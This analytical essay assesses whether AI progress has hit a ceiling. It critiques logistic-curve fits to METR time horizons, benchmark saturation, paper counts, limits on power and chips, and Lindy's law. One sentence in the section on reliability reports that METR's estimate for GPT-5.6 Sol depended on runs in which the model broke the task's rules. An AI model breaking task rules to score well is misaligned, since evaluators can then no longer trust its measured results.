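The table compares METR's horizons for three models with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 200 minutes, an inflection point on 6 June 2025 and a height of 162 minutes when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. This curve should be close to the one that Ge and colleagues fitted. The fourth column gives each model's contribution to a mean squared error over 15 models, and the last gives its squared error in natural logarithms, the scale METR used.

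| Model | METR's horizon | Height of the curve | Contribution in squared minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 5 minutes | 10 seconds | 1.6 | 12 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 minutes | 78 minutes | 13 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 minutes | 126 minutes | 7 | 0.01 |

The curve is too low for GPT-4 by a factor of about 30, but that miss adds only an eighth as much to the error as being 15% too low for o3. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the miss on GPT-4 would have ruled this curve out. The error is low because the curve closely matches the models of late 2024 and 2025, and the five years before them have little effect on the fit.

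Minutes are a defensible unit for estimating how much work a model can take over, but fitting the curve in minutes weights these data poorly. Least squares treats each horizon as equally precise in minutes, even though METR's uncertainty grows with the horizon, so the least certain measurements have the most influence on the fit.

The result depends heavily on which recent models are in the data. o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were released about three and a half months apart, close enough to even spacing for the three-point method. Their horizons of 92, 137 and 162 minutes give a ceiling of 177 minutes. The method produces this ceiling because growth slowed from a factor of 1.49 over the first interval to 1.18 over the second.

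Five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. METR gave it a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure discussed in AXRP's podcast interview with one of the measure's developers, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). If Opus 4.5 replaces GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as the third point, the second growth factor becomes 2.12, so growth seems to have sped up and no logistic curve passes through the three points.

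METR added Opus 4.5 to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date, but the 15 models in the fit do not include it. The Opus 4.5 measurement was too imprecise to refute the fit alone, since the upper end of its range was 4.4 times the estimate. Still, refitting the curve with that one extra model would have shown how unstable the ceiling was. The inflection point also fell only five months before the end of the data, as expected from the bias towards the present.

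### An inflection point depends on the scale

The date of an inflection point, and whether there is one at all, depends on the scale as well as the data. A logistic curve has an inflection point when y is plotted on an ordinary scale. Plotting ln y instead removes it, though the technology and its ceiling are the same, because the slope is then the percentage growth rate, which falls from the start, so the curve bends downwards throughout.

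Other scales move the date. If a forecaster charts y raised to the power p, growth is fastest when

y/L = p / (1 + p)

which happens ln(p)/k after the ordinary inflection point. With the 200-minute curve used above, the results are:

| Quantity charted | Share of the ceiling at the inflection point | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Square of the horizon | 67% | 24 August 2025 |
| Horizon | 50% | 6 June 2025 |
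| Square root of the horizon | 33% | 19 March 2025 |
| Logarithm of the horizon | None | None |

The ordinary scale is natural for sales or barrels of oil, because two barrels are twice as much oil as one, but nobody has shown that a two-hour task requires twice as much ability as a one-hour task. The claim that AI progress passed its inflection point is therefore about a chart of human working hours, and a different measure of ability could give another date for the same models.

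METR assumes in its formula that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and let the relationship take any smooth shape, using results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

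This counts against a slowdown in 2025. The best models went through the range where doublings are easier between GPT-4 in 2023 and the end of 2024, when their time horizons passed half an hour. Each doubling since then has been harder, so if progress is measured by difficulty, the recent period looks faster relative to the earlier one than it does on METR's chart.

Checking whether the doubling time is getting longer, as Yule's test requires of a logistic curve, is more useful than dating an inflection point. For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked how well they predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. Ge and colleagues also attribute recent growth to reasoning models, but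 the acceleration is hard to reconcile with a single logistic curve.

### What later models showed

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its page with an estimated horizon of about 14.5 hours. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is extremely wide, but even its lower end is well above the implied ceiling.

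In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of 16 hours or more. It published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, including tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

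The table compares these results with the ceiling of 3 to 3.7 hours, taking a working week as 40 hours.

| Model | METR result published | Horizon | Multiple of the implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | 1.3–1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 3–4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | At least 4 |
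| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About 40 hours | 11–13 |

The two-part model allowed more growth, but its projections were also too low. Until July 2026 they were close to METR's trend of time horizons doubling every seven months. Extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that trend gives about 3.5 hours in early February 2026 and 5 hours in early June. The model places the inflection point for reasoning in June, with base ability already levelling off, so its ceiling should be very roughly twice the June figure, or about 10 hours.

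*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the fit by Ge and colleagues first among premature predictions of a levelling-off, ahead of the forecasts for solar power. That is a little harsh, since Ge and colleagues had said they were not making a forecast.

They were also right that the exponential forecast was fragile, though it turned out to be too low rather than too high. Extending METR's original seven-month doubling time from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about 9 hours for November 2026, less than a quarter of the reported figure. Growth had sped up from about 10% a month to 21%. Cotra, who works at METR, had allowed for some acceleration. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

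### How reliable are the later horizons?

These horizons are much less precise than those of 2025, mainly because METR ran short of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) enlarged the task suite in January, but only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had a measured human time, and METR estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

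When a model solves nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, so small changes can move the estimate a long way. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models at the time, so one or two more successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. With the May update, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

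METR ran into different difficulties in two evaluations in June 2026. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities, but could not find one. It judged the model to be roughly on trend. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the estimate depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model broke the rules of the task.

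Saturation weakens the exact figures more than it weakens the test of the ceiling. A suite with few tasks longer than a day cannot distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60. But it can show that a horizon is longer than four hours, which is enough to reject a ceiling of 3.7 hours. The doubling time of 3.6 months is less certain because it depends on the longest horizons and on a new set of tasks. METR found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

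The human times are another source of error. METR treats each task's human time as exact, although it may come from one or two people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include the uncertainty in human times | Ranges widen by 14% |
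| Count failed human attempts | Horizons rise by 28–47% |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the differences between people | Horizons move by a factor of 2.3 either way |

In every version the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Errors that multiply all horizons by a similar amount would have this effect, because they shift the line on a logarithmic chart without tilting it. They would also shift the fitted ceiling, so Opus 4.6 would still be three to four times above it. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time would differ from the estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

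A measure that doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans also suggests acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation at Anthropic that used the company's own version of an index Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Progress on that index was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, whereas growth on a logistic curve slows after the inflection point. Much of the supporting evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't fully check this result.

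### Work that needs judgement

METR measures its horizon mostly on self-contained tasks with answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, but this kind of training is much harder when success is vague or takes months to appear. Growth in the horizon therefore doesn't show that AI is improving equally fast at everything.

METR's November update added vaguer tasks, and models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In June, METR had seen Mythos 5 make poor choices on an open-ended research task, both about which measures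 of success to focus on and about which information to prioritise.

The gap is also large in companies' own work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index, all at an 80% success rate. Horizons are much shorter at 80% than at 50%. GPT-5's was 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. The index implied an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

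Part of this difference arises because METR's tasks are designed so that a newcomer can start without background, while a company's research depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a large body of code. Naam's figures matter for forecasting when AI will replace researchers because they describe researchers' work more directly than METR's do.

However, they don't support an inflection point in 2025. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew between June and October 2026, though far more slowly than in the forecasts he criticises. Slow growth from a low level is compatible with a nearby ceiling, a distant one or none, and four months of data aren't enough to tell which. Tasks that need judgement may well follow a different curve from programming tasks, but the 15 horizons that Ge and colleagues fitted contain almost no information about that curve.

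## What would show that AI scaling or a research approach is near its limit?

Strong evidence of a limit would be a shortage of something AI developers can't do without, such as electricity or chips, or a run of results below forecasts made from earlier data. In late 2026, results were mostly ahead of such forecasts. Much of the evidence people cite for a limit is weaker because it would look the same whether or not a limit was close.

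### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so scores flatten near 100% however good the models become. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) shows this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The best score was 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, less than four points higher. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the practical maximum is around 93%.

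AI kept improving after GPT-4, even though these scores almost stopped rising. Over the same two years, METR's time horizon for the best models rose from about 5 minutes to 92 minutes.

A formula that Epoch AI uses to combine maths benchmarks into one index shows how this happens. It gives a model's chance of answering a question correctly as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Ability has no maximum here. If θ rose by the same amount every month forever, p would still follow a logistic curve over time, with a ceiling of 100%. The inflection point would only mark the date when ability matched the difficulty of the question.

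A fairer way to track progress is to convert scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 - p)). On that scale, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, and exactly as big as going from 96% to 98%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says his forecasts were too low partly because he didn't appreciate how much small gains at low scores mean.

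The next test was Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder and covers many academic subjects. Its first score in the table comes from the paper that introduced the test (Phan and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*), its second from Lee and its third from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date | Best score | Points gained per month | Log-odds gained per month |
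|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8% | | |
| April 2026 | 44.7% | 2.4 | 0.15 |
| November 2026 | 74.2% | 4.2 | 0.18 |

The model in the last row could use tools, which probably explains some of its gain, so the apparent speed-up is uncertain. But the scores show no sign of levelling off yet. At 4.2 points a month, the score would reach 100% in about six months, so its growth has to slow by mid-2027 even if models improve faster than ever.

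Scores that stalled well below the maximum would be more informative. If models from several developers got stuck at 60% on many different tests, and skilled people could answer the remaining questions, something would probably be limiting the models.

Tests hard enough to show whether AI is near a limit are getting expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it, he adds. A slowdown in measured progress may therefore be due to a shortage of hard tests.

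### Counts of systems and papers

Another approach is to measure how much AI research is being done. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In their fit, the current wave, based on deep learning (training many-layered neural networks), grows fastest in 2024 and fades around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. They concluded that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

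The 2040 date follows from the fitted curve. Jin and colleagues end each wave two standard deviations after its midpoint, when a logistic curve has reached 97% of its ceiling. The midpoint is mid-2024 and the standard deviation is 7.9 years, so the wave ends in 2040. But the data stop in 2023, when the fitted wave was at about 42% of its ceiling, so they include none of the slowdown. The bias towards the present would also produce an inflection point this close to the end of the data.

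The three-wave curve fits the record very closely, with an r² of 0.9996. It scored 168.6 on the Akaike criterion, where lower is better, against 443.7 for an exponential. Jin and colleagues took this as strong evidence against continued exponential growth. However, they also fitted a log-periodic power law, a curve known from research on financial bubbles, and it scored 168.9. In its usual form, that curve accelerates towards a critical date. The scores therefore give little reason to prefer a curve that levels off over one that can accelerate. The 95% band around the forecast doesn't show this, because they calculated it with a formula for straight-line regression that leaves out the uncertainty in the ceiling.

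Jin and colleagues then checked their result against papers on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work. For the category "computation and language", which includes most research on language models, a single logistic curve gave a ceiling of 34,420 papers. The curve reaches about 20,400 in 2023, which leaves room for about 14,000 more papers in all the years after that.

arXiv's listing *Authors and titles for 2025* has 23,690 entries for the category, including cross-lists, which are papers whose main category is something else. In the December 2023 listing for *Computation and Language*, at least 637 of 1,006 entries, or 63%, had it as their main category. If the share was similar in 2025, about 15,000 of that year's papers belonged mainly to the category. With or without cross-lists, one year's papers would have used up all the remaining room.

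Jin and colleagues don't explain how they selected papers, so they may have counted a narrower set. Comparing the direction of change largely avoids this problem. Their curve implies that the number of new papers fell from about 4,000 in 2023 to 3,100 in 2025 and 2,300 in 2026. Contaldi (2026), using counts that include cross-lists, found that submissions in the category rose by 21% in the first nine months of 2025 and by another 19% in the same months of 2026. Growth had slowed from a trend of 44% a year, but submissions were still rising in years when the curve implied a decline.

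Paper counts would be a poor measure of AI's limits even if a logistic curve fit them perfectly, because they partly reflect how easy it has become to write a paper. Contaldi found that mathematics submissions outside computer science doubled in the year to September 2026, after developers released AI agents that could carry out long tasks on their own. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month, which could flatten the curve by itself.

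Other counts of activity kept rising after the supposed peak of 2024. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) reports that reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, assessed 6,954 papers for the 2024 meeting and 40,458 for 2027. Extrapolating such growth is no more reliable than fitting a ceiling to it. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) projects 1.7 million new computer science papers in 2035 if the recent trend continues, but this figure depends heavily on the growth law chosen.

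### The pre-training slowdown of 2024

Reports from inside the leading companies are better evidence because they concern how well a method works. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. For years, developers improved their models mainly by using more text and computing power at this stage, which is what "scaling" usually means.

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. These were informed observations about one method, but many commentators concluded from them that AI progress as a whole was hitting a wall.

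Falling returns to pre-training were nothing new. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that a model's prediction error was roughly proportional to

C^(-0.05)

where C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and the next 11% costs ten times as much again. Improvement by this route gets steadily more expensive, but the formula has no point at which it stops. (Later versions add a minimum error, since nobody can predict text perfectly.)

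A developer can also shift spending to a different training method. Suppose a company spends $100 million on pre-training and $1 million on training the model to reason step by step, and a tenfold increase in either would improve the model equally. The increase would cost $900 million for pre-training but only $9 million for reasoning. The company would put more into reasoning, and its models could improve faster than before even though the returns to pre-training had not improved. After two tenfold increases, both budgets would be $100 million, and progress would become expensive again unless someone found a third method.

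Something like this seems to have happened with reasoning models. Epoch AI found that, on three of its four measures, they brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. It can't attribute all of this to reasoning itself, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power per answer within the same few months.

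Pre-training didn't stop helping either. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra computing power when models answer, and software that lets models act as agents. He judged that all four were still working as of October 2026.

To show that the whole approach is near its limit, one would need to find that each of these methods is yielding less for every tenfold increase in spending, with no replacement in sight. Developers can look for this by training a series of increasingly large models and changing one thing at a time. Outsiders mostly see finished models, which combine all the methods, so they struggle to tell which method has weakened.

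### Limits on power, chips, data and money

A shortage of inputs can reveal a limit before growth slows at all. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of several inputs would allow by 2030. Its central estimates, as multiples of the computing power used to train GPT-4, were:

| Input | Largest possible training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
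| Electric power | 10,000 times GPT-4 |
| Chips | 50,000 times GPT-4 |
| Data | 80,000 times GPT-4 |

The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes 6.6 years, so a trend starting at GPT-4's release in March 2023 would reach the power limit in late 2029. This calculation doesn't require a visible bend in the curve, and each part of it can be checked against plans for power stations and chip factories.

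When the use of an input grows exponentially, a forecaster can know roughly when it will run short even if estimates of the supply are very uncertain, as these are. For data, the top of Epoch AI's range was more than 3,000 times the bottom, but at fourfold growth a year, that difference shifts the date by only about six years. Hubbert's date for the US oil peak was similarly insensitive to his estimate of total recoverable oil.

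Money also limits scaling. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single run would cost $1 trillion by about 2035. Todd puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 at $100 billion. Revenue is growing fast, but training costs can't keep growing faster than revenue indefinitely.

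Jin and colleagues also fitted logistic curves to inputs and concluded that bottlenecks in data and computing power would become more apparent after 2035. They measured data by the number of internet users and computing power by the number of transistors on a new graphics chip. Neither number closely measures what developers run short of. A company can connect more chips, much as chipmakers added processor cores when clock speeds stalled, and generate training data with other models.

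All these limits apply to the size of training runs. After runs stop growing, ability can still rise if researchers find ways to get more from the same computing power. An input limit is therefore strong evidence that one source of growth will weaken, but much weaker evidence of a ceiling on ability.

Even people who expect very fast progress think that slower growth in inputs could slow it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with their own scenario, in which AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the same transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect it to take longer than that because growth in training compute and the research workforce should slow,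 unless AI's own contribution to research makes up the difference.

### Predictions on data left out of the fit

A slowdown should also make forecasts keep turning out too high. Epoch AI ran this kind of test in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to only the early data for each of its four measures, compared their predictions with later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. For METR's time horizon, the first fit used data up to January 2024.

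Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit three of the measures best. The time horizon was on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the test couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions, but adds that WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change.

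This test is much better evidence than the closeness of the 2026 logistic fit to METR's time horizons, because it scores each curve on points that weren't used to fit it. But the eight curves range from steady growth to growth that becomes infinite on a fixed date. None of them levels off, so the test couldn't have shown a ceiling. If growth had been slowing, the straight line would have scored best, and its predictions would have been too high.

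Including a logistic and a Gompertz curve would make the comparison fairer. It would still provide little evidence about how high a ceiling is, because curves with very different ceilings can give nearly the same forecast six months ahead.

The three measures that accelerated also concentrate on mathematics and programming, so a slowdown elsewhere could go unnoticed. Evidence of a slowdown would be convincing if results fell below the earlier trend for several six-month periods in a row, on tests that covered more kinds of work and where scores were still well below the maximum.

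### How forecasts of AI progress have done

People who expected AI progress to slow over the 18 months to October 2026 were mostly wrong. Todd scored forecasts from that period, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

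| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

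The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026.

Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was too low because the new trend continued. Some other forecasts were too high, and his estimate of $225 billion in revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by then.

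This record is strong evidence against the view that AI had reached a limit in 2024 or 2025. It is weaker evidence about the next few years because the questions were closely related. A single cause, such as the success of reasoning models, could make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too low, so the four results in the table are closer to one independent surprise than to four.

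### How long should a trend of unknown cause last?

Some people think the causes of AI progress are too poorly understood for any of this evidence to help. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests they default to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which gives another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

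To derive these figures, suppose someone comes across a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction r of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the trend is a years old, its total length T is a/r, and the chance that T exceeds some length t is

P(T > t) = P(r < a/t) = a/t

With a = 7, the chance of lasting past nine years is 7/9, or 78%. The chance of ending within two more years is therefore 1 - 7/9, or 22%. Other periods work the same way:

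| Further years | Chance that the trend has ended |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 21 | 75% |
| 63 | 90% |

Under this distribution, the median is seven more years and the mean is infinite, although Alexander writes that the trend should continue for seven years "on average". The mean is the chance that the trend is still going, added up over all future dates. After s more years that chance is 7/(7 + s), which shrinks too slowly for the total to be finite.

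The answer depends on the starting date. Counted from 2012, when deep learning began winning image-recognition contests, the trend has about a 13% chance of ending within two years. Counted from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it has about a 55% chance. There is a good case for the later date, because Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up around then. The next change could be another acceleration, so neither 22% nor 55% is the chance that AI will level off.

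It is also doubtful that people ask how long a trend will last at a random moment in its life. They start asking once the trend has become impressive or seems to be in trouble, and both are more likely at some stages than at others.

A more serious objection is that the rule ignores the resources needed to continue a trend. If progress depends on training runs that grow fourfold a year, seven more years would require runs about 16,000 times as large as today's. Each year would use far more power, chips and money than the one before, so a trend that easily lasted seven years could still be unable to last another seven. Alexander would probably accept this, since he says the best method is to understand the process and offers the rule only for cases of true ignorance. AI forecasters are no longer that ignorant, because they have estimates, however rough, of power and chip supply.

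Alexander also argues that anyone who expects AI to stop short of some dangerous level should either present a model of its progress or explain why they reject the default. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI will reach that level. If getting there takes more than seven more years of the same trend, the chance under the default is below 50%.

Intel's clock speeds show how the rule can fail. In 2002 they had been rising for 31 years, since the company's first processor, so the rule would have given a 6% chance that the rise would end within two years. It did end, and engineers who had calculated the chips' heat output had good reason to expect it. A single miss at 6% doesn't refute the rule. To test it, someone would have to list many trends before knowing how they ended, then count how many continued for at least as long as they had already lasted.
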